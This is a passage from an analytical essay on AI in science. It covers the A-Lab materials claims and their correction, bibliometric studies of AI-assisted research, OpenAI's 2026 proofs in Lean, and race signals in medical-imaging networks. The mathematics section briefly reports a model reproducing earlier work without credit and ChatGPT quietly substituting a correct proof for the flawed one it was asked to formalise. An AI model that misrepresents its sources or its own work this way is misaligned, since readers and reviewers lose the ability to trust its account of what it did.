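Leeman and colleagues were at a disadvantage because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own matches were definitive. They could still make their main point without identifying every powder. A chemist who claims a new compound has to show that known compounds explain the evidence less well, and Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab team had mostly looked for confirmation.

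### Where judgement failed and who answered for it

About two years after publication, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, withdrew the claim of novelty. They wrote that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and that readers could misinterpret the original wording. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four undecided. The team dropped another compound because they had included it in the training data by mistake. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted.)

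The explanation about novelty is only partly convincing. The original paper did define its targets as new to the laboratory, but the same sentence added that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58. That means the paper presented those 52 as new to science, not just to the laboratory. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

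The two groups disagree less about what was made than their totals suggest. The A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. For the magnesium and nickel oxide, both can agree on what was in the crucible. The A-Lab team's rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a chosen composition, but much too generous if the aim is to discover materials.

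People made the most important mistake before the robots started. They treated a compound as possibly new if the Materials Project listed it as theoretical, meaning that it was absent from the standard database of known structures. But the Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound could be mistaken for a new one. The team searched other records for matching compositions but evidently missed some known compounds.

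They had another chance later, when an ordered structure matched the measurements poorly and they suspected disorder. They tried a disordered structure, and someone then had good reason to ask whether chemists already knew the disordered compound. A person was overseeing the software at the right moment but was checking whether the model matched the pattern, not whether the result was new, and a human check does little good if the person asks the wrong question.

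The scientists who signed the paper took responsibility for it in the ordinary sense, by explaining the errors, redoing the analysis and changing the title. But outsiders did much of the work of finding the errors, and submitted their critique within about two months, long before the official record changed. A one-sentence summary above the corrected text in the US National Library of Medicine's archive still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

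Both projects have continued, and by August 2024 Google DeepMind had expanded its public list to more than 520,000 materials by including those very close to stable. The review *From prediction to realization* reports that, at the time of its publication, chemists had made only several hundred of the millions of structures predicted to be stable. At the pace of its first 17 days, the A-Lab would need about 314 years to try making all 384,870 crystals on the earlier list.

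Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now runs through the night, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. People still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, is also chief science officer of Radical AI, which is building its own self-driving laboratory.

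### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Two projects in one field cannot show how AI affects science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues tried to measure this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers came from research that used AI, from early machine learning to recent systems. When they checked the model against papers labelled by experts, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

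Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Collectively, though, the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers. The team measured this by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then comparing how widely samples of the two groups spread. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less, as measured by how often papers that built on the same work cited each other.

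The comparison provides little evidence that AI caused the individual advantages. A scientist with a large grant, plenty of computing power and three postdocs would probably publish more than her colleagues even without AI, and she is also more likely to use it. Some of the threefold difference must come from who adopts the tools, but the comparison cannot measure how much.

The evidence that AI narrows research has a similar problem. AI needs data, so scientists who already work where data are plentiful will tend to adopt it first. Their papers would cluster in those areas even if AI had not changed anyone's choice of topic. Hao and colleagues think AI pulls research towards areas rich in data. This is plausible, and DeepMind's list fits the idea because so many of its entries are variations on known crystals. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow similar scientists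 over time and see whether those who took up AI changed their topics more than the others.

A narrower spread among AI papers means that each thousand papers cover slightly less ground, but science as a whole could still cover more if AI lets people write many more papers. It would be a bad sign if the additional papers replaced work in neglected areas, but less worrying if they added to it.

For *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in Science in 2025, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted to three large repositories between 2018 and 2024. To detect language model use, they compared abstracts written before such tools were common with model-produced versions, then looked for the model's traces in newer abstracts. They treated each author's first flagged paper as the point of adoption and compared the author's output before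 and after it.

Output rose by about a third among authors in physics, mathematics and computing, and by more than half in biology and the social sciences. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at up to 89%, which suggests that the tools help people who find it hard to write in English. Authors who used language models also cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less cited papers. Papers with more complex prose used to be more likely to be published in a journal, but among papers written with a language model, they were less likely to be. Editors therefore have more manuscripts to read and can no longer rely on polished writing as a sign of careful work.

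Following the same authors over time rules out some explanations that Hao and colleagues could not exclude, such as a permanent difference in talent, but not a change in circumstances. Someone with four projects to write up may start using a language model because she is busy, and she would have posted more papers that year anyway. An author who posts more papers also has more chances to be flagged as using a model, so the apparent date of adoption will tend to fall in a productive period. The method also misses people who heavily edit the model's text or use it only for code.

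Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that scientists who use AI produce more papers, but more papers don't necessarily mean more observations of the world. A chemist who saves two weeks of writing by using a language model could run another experiment, but she could just as easily write another paper about the old one.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett think the danger is that researchers will believe they are seeing more widely than they are. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in Nature in 2024, they sorted proposals for using AI in science by the role scientists imagine for it. An "Oracle" reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" generates data in place of people or measurements that are hard to get, a "Quant" analyses datasets too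 large for humans, and an "Arbiter" judges papers. Each role appeals to scientists because it seems to offer a way to overcome a human limitation, such as bias or lack of time.

Messeri and Crockett start from the way people depend on one another's knowledge. Most of us think we understand how a zip or a toilet works until somebody asks us to explain it, partly because we confuse what we know with what we could look up or ask. An AI system that gives quick, confident answers is especially tempting to rely on in this way. They expect researchers to make three mistakes as a result. Researchers may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And they may believe AI has no standpoint, although its data and design reflect the choices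 of particular people.

These mistakes would reinforce one another across a field. If questions suited to AI attract the money and the best students, other methods decline, and fewer people remain who could notice what the AI approach leaves out. Messeri and Crockett call the result a scientific monoculture, comparing it to a farm that grows a single crop and can lose everything to one pest. Scientists could then produce more research but understand less of what they study.

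The DeepMind list illustrates the mistake about breadth. The software represented only ordered crystals at absolute zero, so its table of 384,870 stable crystals is not the survey of what chemistry allows that it appears to be. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that polymers, glasses and composites were never candidates. Messeri and Crockett would also expect the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, but it would look the same if researchers were under no illusion and had simply moved to topics with plentiful data.

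The best reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always learned from tools and colleagues they only partly understood, as the early microscopists did. Understanding belongs to a community as much as to an individual, so a field can know a great deal even if each member overestimates how much she understands. Messeri and Crockett also rely largely on research about human reasoning in general, and neither Hao nor Kusumegi measured what scientists believe about their own understanding. In the A-Lab's case, any illusion was brief outside the team, because chemists who knew how such metals behave saw the problem almost at once. If language models lead authors to a wider range of earlier work, AI may sometimes correct the narrowness that Messeri and Crockett fear.

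This reply succeeds as long as enough people can check results without depending on the same tools. That seems true of solid-state chemistry today, but the scale of the checking is a concern. Seven chemists wrote a 29-page paper about 43 compounds, and DeepMind's list contains about 9,000 times as many. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that nobody could compare so many entries with the literature by hand. They want developers to build more chemistry into the software, beginning with the fact that the rare-earth metals behave very similarly. Such a filter might remove a large part of the list in an afternoon, but only a person who already knows the chemistry would think to ask for it.

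## Mathematical proofs released before people understood them

Seven chemists could re-examine 43 compounds, but nobody could re-examine DeepMind's whole list. Mathematicians can avoid this problem because software can check every step of a proof without anyone having to understand it. If people can safely accept AI's results in any field, it should be mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, which tested this idea.

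### Eleven results and the missing credit

In May, OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Suppose someone marks dots on a large sheet of paper and counts the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős conjectured that, even with the best arrangement, the count grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. The disproof shows that it can grow faster than he conjectured. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and that OpenAI found the disproof while testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

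Other mathematicians soon used the result. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from it, one of which refutes a well-known conjecture about sums and products. But Melanie Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, had noticed that the proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it would be "professional malpractice" for a person to know those ideas and leave them out.

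An early version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found the ten advances using about $2,000 of computing. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

One of the ten proofs improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. It depends on an argument that Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented that argument as new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes Miller as saying that the company was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way".

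Another result shows that some groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, cannot be closely approximated by simpler ones. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but he blamed the press release for saying the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI changed that wording and promised small updates to the paper. It also repeated that it took responsibility for correctness, but Miller had complained about something else.

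Miller would find it hard to show that anyone acted deliberately, since a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it. However, misconduct rules also cover recklessness. Wood had publicly described the same fault in May, so by August OpenAI had good reason to search the literature thoroughly before publishing.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

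Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid could do this.

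The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as one version of the official problem allows. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

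According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on Tuesday 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set AI agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished that Saturday, 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

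People chose the problem, steered the search and decided to announce the result, but they largely relied on software to decide what to believe, which had been the ecologist's hardest task in the reservoir example. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited AI in the headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below.

The European Mathematical Society called the announcement "a milestone in the history of mathematics" in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans" and might help the field after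 serious rewriting.

### Buckmaster's allegations and OpenAI's denial

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released their own AI-assisted work showing that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster said that they had made significant progress towards Navier–Stokes in August, but that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. According to Scientific American, he said that OpenAI's researchers then used their model to complete the work with a single prompt. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that the pair had spent months developing.

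OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it became public. After finishing, it offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority and offered to show them all its prompts. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted the pair, who had published proofs in Lean, with OpenAI, which first presented its result on a call with reporters. OpenAI published its paper and Lean code the same day.

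The two sides agree that OpenAI started because of a rumour, but disagree about how much the rumour contained. OpenAI had agents try both possible answers, which suggests that its researchers did not know which was right, although only OpenAI has described how it divided the work. Its defence that the two teams proved different results applies to the Euler equations, where its proof uses no outside force. Its Navier–Stokes proof does use one, as Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler work did, but this similarity is weak evidence because the official problem had allowed a force since 2000. The dated prompts would be much better evidence, and would show whether there was one prompt or many.

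Even if the rumour was only that somebody had succeeded, it was far more useful to OpenAI than it would have been to a rival mathematician ten years ago, because OpenAI needed four days to catch up and she would have needed months or years. Mathematicians have always taken some risk by talking openly about half-finished work, but a company with 10,000 agents makes that risk much greater.

OpenAI also says that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. When Mestre complained about the viral enzymes, Anthropic flatly denied training Claude on users' conversations. OpenAI's statement is less reassuring, and possibly more candid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use such companies'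 tools for unpublished discoveries, and OpenAI's statement seems to imply that they probably can.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a short list of basic assumptions. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, it makes no difference whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the coded theorem follows from the assumptions.

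People still have to check that nobody has added a convenient assumption or skipped a step with Lean's placeholder command, though other software can search for both. It is harder to confirm that the coded theorem means what the author says it means.

Suppose a bakery claims that it never runs short of bread. Its manager writes this as a theorem that *s* − *d* is never less than zero, where *s* is the number of loaves the bakery has and *d* is the number customers order. The claim is false if the bakery has three loaves and customers order five. But the programmer who puts it into Lean declares *s* and *d* to be natural numbers, which are the counting numbers. Lean has no negative natural numbers, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. This makes the theorem true for every *s* and *d*, and the kernel correctly accepts a one-line proof, even though the bakery can still be two loaves short.

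The main attraction of checking a proof in Lean is that people need to examine only the theorem and the definitions it uses, and can leave the proof to the kernel. For a famous problem, this may reduce what they have to read from a million lines of code to a few pages. Anyone who knows how Lean treats subtraction, for example, would spot at once a theorem that was misstated because of it. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) warned in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, that translating between computer code and human concepts was the weak point of such proofs.

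### Two proofs of one theorem

A correct Lean proof of the right theorem can still differ from the proof people are reading. On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues showed that this had happened with Navier–Stokes.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) began *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with an example from school algebra. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

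They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. In one step, the paper solves an auxiliary equation by dividing the strength of each frequency *k* in a wave pattern by a number that can be very small. The result stays bounded only if the pattern is smooth enough, as measured by how many of its derivatives are bounded. According to the paper, bounding *m* derivatives of the result requires bounding *m* + 4 derivatives of the original pattern. The Lean code proves a weaker statement, which requires *m* + 5. The paper adds up terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, while the code uses terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. Both sums are finite.

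The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must be identical. Both the paper and the code limit the effect of pressure, but the code's limit also depends on how sharply the difference between the solutions varies from place to place. The code also derives its limit differently, avoiding a theorem that the paper cites from earlier literature. Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it described each mismatch in less than four minutes, much less time than checking by hand took.

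They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but OpenAI is conceding the main point, which is that software has checked a different proof from the one mathematicians are trying to learn from. OpenAI had described the code as formalising "the results presented in" its paper, which may be true of the main theorem but not of these intermediate results.

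The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the *m* + 4 result in her own work. Lean has not checked that result, so she has to go through the argument herself, as she would with any other unrefereed paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. This limit concerns the worst cases, and programmers routinely show that particular programs stop. Mathematicians can likewise check particular translations, though someone has to do the work.

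### 722 manuscripts and a proof held back

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It released a much larger collection on 6 October. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI said the others could contain errors.

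If two mathematicians spent two weeks on each manuscript, reading the whole collection would take 2,888 working weeks, or about 60 years of one person's time. Some manuscripts presumably need only an afternoon, but someone has to look at them to find out which.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released its model's work on two of them. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how much space a thin needle needs to turn round. The other concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how fast algorithms can be.

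Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want proof that the theory can be built on exact foundations. The Millennium problem asks for this "existence" proof and for proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory has no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes the company's announcement, which said that its models had produced a written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

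OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by David Gross, who kept it private while they decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, which they had checked against the problem. They still withheld the written proof, saying they did "not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

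In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argued that OpenAI had proved only a weak kind of existence. This roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit, without showing that the limit behaves like the theory physicists want. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote in the official description of the problem that this is not enough unless other arguments establish the limit's properties. The committee, which includes Jaffe, considered the existence part solved. Witten called the proof "a very important milestone" and thought the mass gap was probably still far off.

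Woit is a fierce critic of hype in physics, and his view is disputed. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides are arguing about whether the theorem coded in Lean answers the question that Jaffe and Witten asked.

In late November the committee released the rest of the material, citing "a good deal of controversy" about its decision. Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, found the committee's assessments of the additional physics claims highly incomplete. He also thought it was "simply fraudulent" for OpenAI to describe one of them as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction had no Higgs field. If OpenAI had released the material in October, other physicists could have tested it a month earlier.

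### Whether answers are enough

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter saying that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* later gave the number as 27. The medallists argued that solving a problem is a means to understanding, which takes time and conversation. Companies that use famous problems to measure their models can get the answers without most of the understanding mathematicians wanted from them.

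A doctoral student might learn a branch of geometry by working on a problem from her supervisor that should take her two years. If a model's answer appears in her third month, she can still learn the geometry, just as students learn from textbook exercises with answers at the back, but she can no longer base a thesis or job application on solving the problem first. Fewer people may then spend two years learning geometry, which would leave the field with fewer experts to read the next 700 manuscripts.

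Alper and colleagues add that results need human authors who take responsibility for them, and that everyone should be able to check an argument without a company's equipment. The International Mathematical Union endorsed their declaration. Alper and colleagues also explain that companies are so interested in mathematics because software can check formal proofs automatically, which gives developers almost unlimited feedback for training models. Some of those models have uses that many mathematicians dislike.

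OpenAI's case for sharing results is also strong. A theorem is just as true if a machine found it, and other people may need it. If the company kept its answers private, mathematicians could waste years on problems it had already solved. OpenAI says it hopes mathematicians will put the results in context and bring the ideas "to life", and this did happen with the May disproof, which led to five papers within three months. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that the August result about groups drew on, called that result "creative and at the same time elementary". The trouble with the Navier–Stokes proof seems to be largely that it is long and badly written, which better writing could partly fix.

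Many critics also want the results published. Woit called the Yang–Mills manuscript "slop" but still wanted to see it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of prominent mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. But if companies do obtain significant results, it asks them to release those results as soon as possible. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it asks companies to search the literature for earlier ideas, rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, publish the prompts and computing costs, and provide a Lean version where possible. It also asks them to help pay for the work of understanding these proofs, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

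AGMAI asks companies that release many results at once to say how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. This request deserves more attention than it has received, because a model that solves 722 problems out of 1,000 is much more reliable than one that solves 722 out of 50,000.

### Who decided, and who could have stopped them

OpenAI decided when to announce each result and what outsiders could see.

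| Announcement in 2026 | What outsiders received with it |
|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Papers, Lean proofs and the model's account of its thinking |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | A paper and a Lean proof |
| More than 100 solved problems, 21 September | The number, with no proofs |
| The October collection | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs |
| Yang–Mills, 26 October | A press release |

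OpenAI didn't need permission to release the proofs, because it owns the model and anyone may publish a theorem. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. That is true, but an amateur who solves an open problem doesn't wait to be asked either, though an amateur rarely leaves other people with 60 years of reading. AHM makes a stronger point in calling the release "a demonstration of power", because OpenAI could choose how much work to create for a profession that had no say.

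AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, provides advice and publicity but not oversight, which requires the power to stop or change something. OpenAI approached some of AGMAI's members about setting up an external board, and they chose to form an independent, unpaid group of nine instead. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the group has no decision-making power at any company. OpenAI has said that the group will not advise it on the pace of its internal work.

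Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who signed the September letter, accepts in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that companies can ignore the group or use it for public relations. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about OpenAI's standards if they refused to say how to improve them. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them those standards if they had cared. Both may be right. Many mathematicians at least want their objections heard, since nearly 8,000 had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

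AHM went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It argued that the company had ignored AGMAI's main request, to stop testing advanced problems on private models, only a week after the group made it. The October release doesn't quite prove this, because the model could have written all the manuscripts before the request, and AGMAI had also asked for prompt publication. Still, refusing to cooperate is one of the few choices mathematicians have. A boycott would probably deprive OpenAI of some expert help and goodwill without stopping its agents, and it would leave fewer critics able to see what the company was doing.

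The Yang–Mills committee had more power than AGMAI because it could withhold the proof, which it did for a month. Its members said they had not sought the task and thought it was their responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. That would also have been a good reason to delay the announcement. Because OpenAI had already announced the proof, withholding the text protected nobody from a false claim and kept outsiders from testing it. One reader of Woit's blog compared this to a preprint server that posts the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers.

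AGMAI called for the immediate release of the proof, but the committee kept the text private for several more weeks. Witten, who sits on AGMAI, and Jaffe, who sits on the committee, together wrote the official problem that the proof was meant to solve.

A rule that companies announce a proof only on the day they publish it would have avoided most of this trouble. People could enforce it without having to understand 1,147 pages. Mathematicians cannot impose the rule on OpenAI, but journalists could apply it by waiting to report a solution until people outside the company can read it.

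## Medical images that show more than a doctor can see

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof they cannot follow, but radiologists have no comparable tool. If software marks an X-ray as suspicious, a radiologist can look at the image herself, order another test or wait to see whether the patient falls ill. Looking is the quickest of these, and most plans for human oversight in medicine depend on it, but it works only if she can see what the software responded to.

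### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard neural networks can. They trained networks on large American image collections, using patients' self-reported race, and also tested them on images from other hospitals.

Their measure is roughly how often a network gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient's image than to the image of a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1. In tests on images from other hospitals, the networks scored 0.91 or more on chest X-rays and 0.87 or more on chest CT scans. On mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, they scored 0.81.

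The networks might have picked up something simple that differs on average between groups, so the team tried to predict race from such traits alone. Predictions from body mass index scored 0.55, those from breast density and age 0.61, and those from the patient's diagnoses at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the score to only 0.65. The networks did just as well on patients with no sign of disease, and nearly as well after the team clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone. A network's score did fall to 0.75 when the team trained it on data with equal rates of disease in each group, but balancing data usually means discarding some, which could lower the score by itself.

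The team could not trace the signal to any one part of the image either. They cut X-rays into nine squares, and a single square was usually almost as informative as the whole image. They also filtered images until the team's radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well.

The worry is that a network trained to find disease, rather than to predict race, also learns to recognise race. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues tested this by training a network to detect disease and then freezing it. They added one new layer to predict race from the frozen network's internal description of each image, and it scored 0.86. This shows that a diagnostic network can carry a good deal of information about race, but not that it uses the information in its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure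 harm themselves but relied on earlier research in which chest X-ray networks wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones.

Later researchers have explained part of the finding. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects what networks predict about race. Correcting for these differences made networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately but did much worse on race, and that their race predictions did not carry over well between hospitals. The networks seemed to be guessing race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The chest X-ray result did carry over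 between hospitals, so the ultrasound study doesn't refute it, but some of what looked like a hidden property of bodies may come from differences between hospitals.

### Why looking does not help

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 40 of them from women with cancer. Ten of those 40 women belong to a minority for whom the software misses three cancers in ten, compared with two in ten for everyone else. Over the year, the software misses one more cancer in this group than it would at the lower rate. The radiologist sees nothing odd in the image and may never learn that the patient came back with a tumour.

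A health service with the records of 100 such radiologists would have 1,000 cancers from the same group. The software would have missed 300 of them instead of 200, and a statistician would notice at once if somebody had recorded which women belonged to the group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend collecting this information and checking how well software performs by race, sex and age. They doubt that developers could instead remove race from the images, because the signal is spread so widely.

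Banerjee and colleagues concluded that human oversight is of limited use against this problem. Their conclusion holds for the doctor reading the image, who lacks the knowledge that blame normally requires, but it is too pessimistic about oversight in general. Hospitals, regulators and developers can detect the pattern by counting errors, so they have a duty to check for it, which the doctor cannot do for them.

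### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence of what happens when people act on AI findings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after their own reading they could turn on marks around suspicious spots. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

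| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and recalled only seven more women needlessly. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

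The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a clear result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, the limit the team had set in advance for an acceptable result. This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI is not much worse than two without it, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

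Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the interval cancer rates correspond to only about 11 fewer cancers afterwards (82 with AI and 93 without). Two randomised groups of this size should have had roughly the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference of 65, and the rest were presumably tumours that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended or would never have caused trouble. AI did not increase the detection of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Longer follow-up could show how many of the women benefited.

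The radiologists made decisions of their own. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women, so they overruled the software about 400 times. But the software had already determined how many radiologists would look at each image. The trial's designers also wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and more relaxed about low-risk ones, and called this effect "a beneficial bias".

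The trial did not record race because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, do not routinely collect it. Up to 35% of the women eligible for screening came from immigrant backgrounds, and the trial could not show whether the software performed worse for some of them.

### Newer studies and the cancers that readers dismissed

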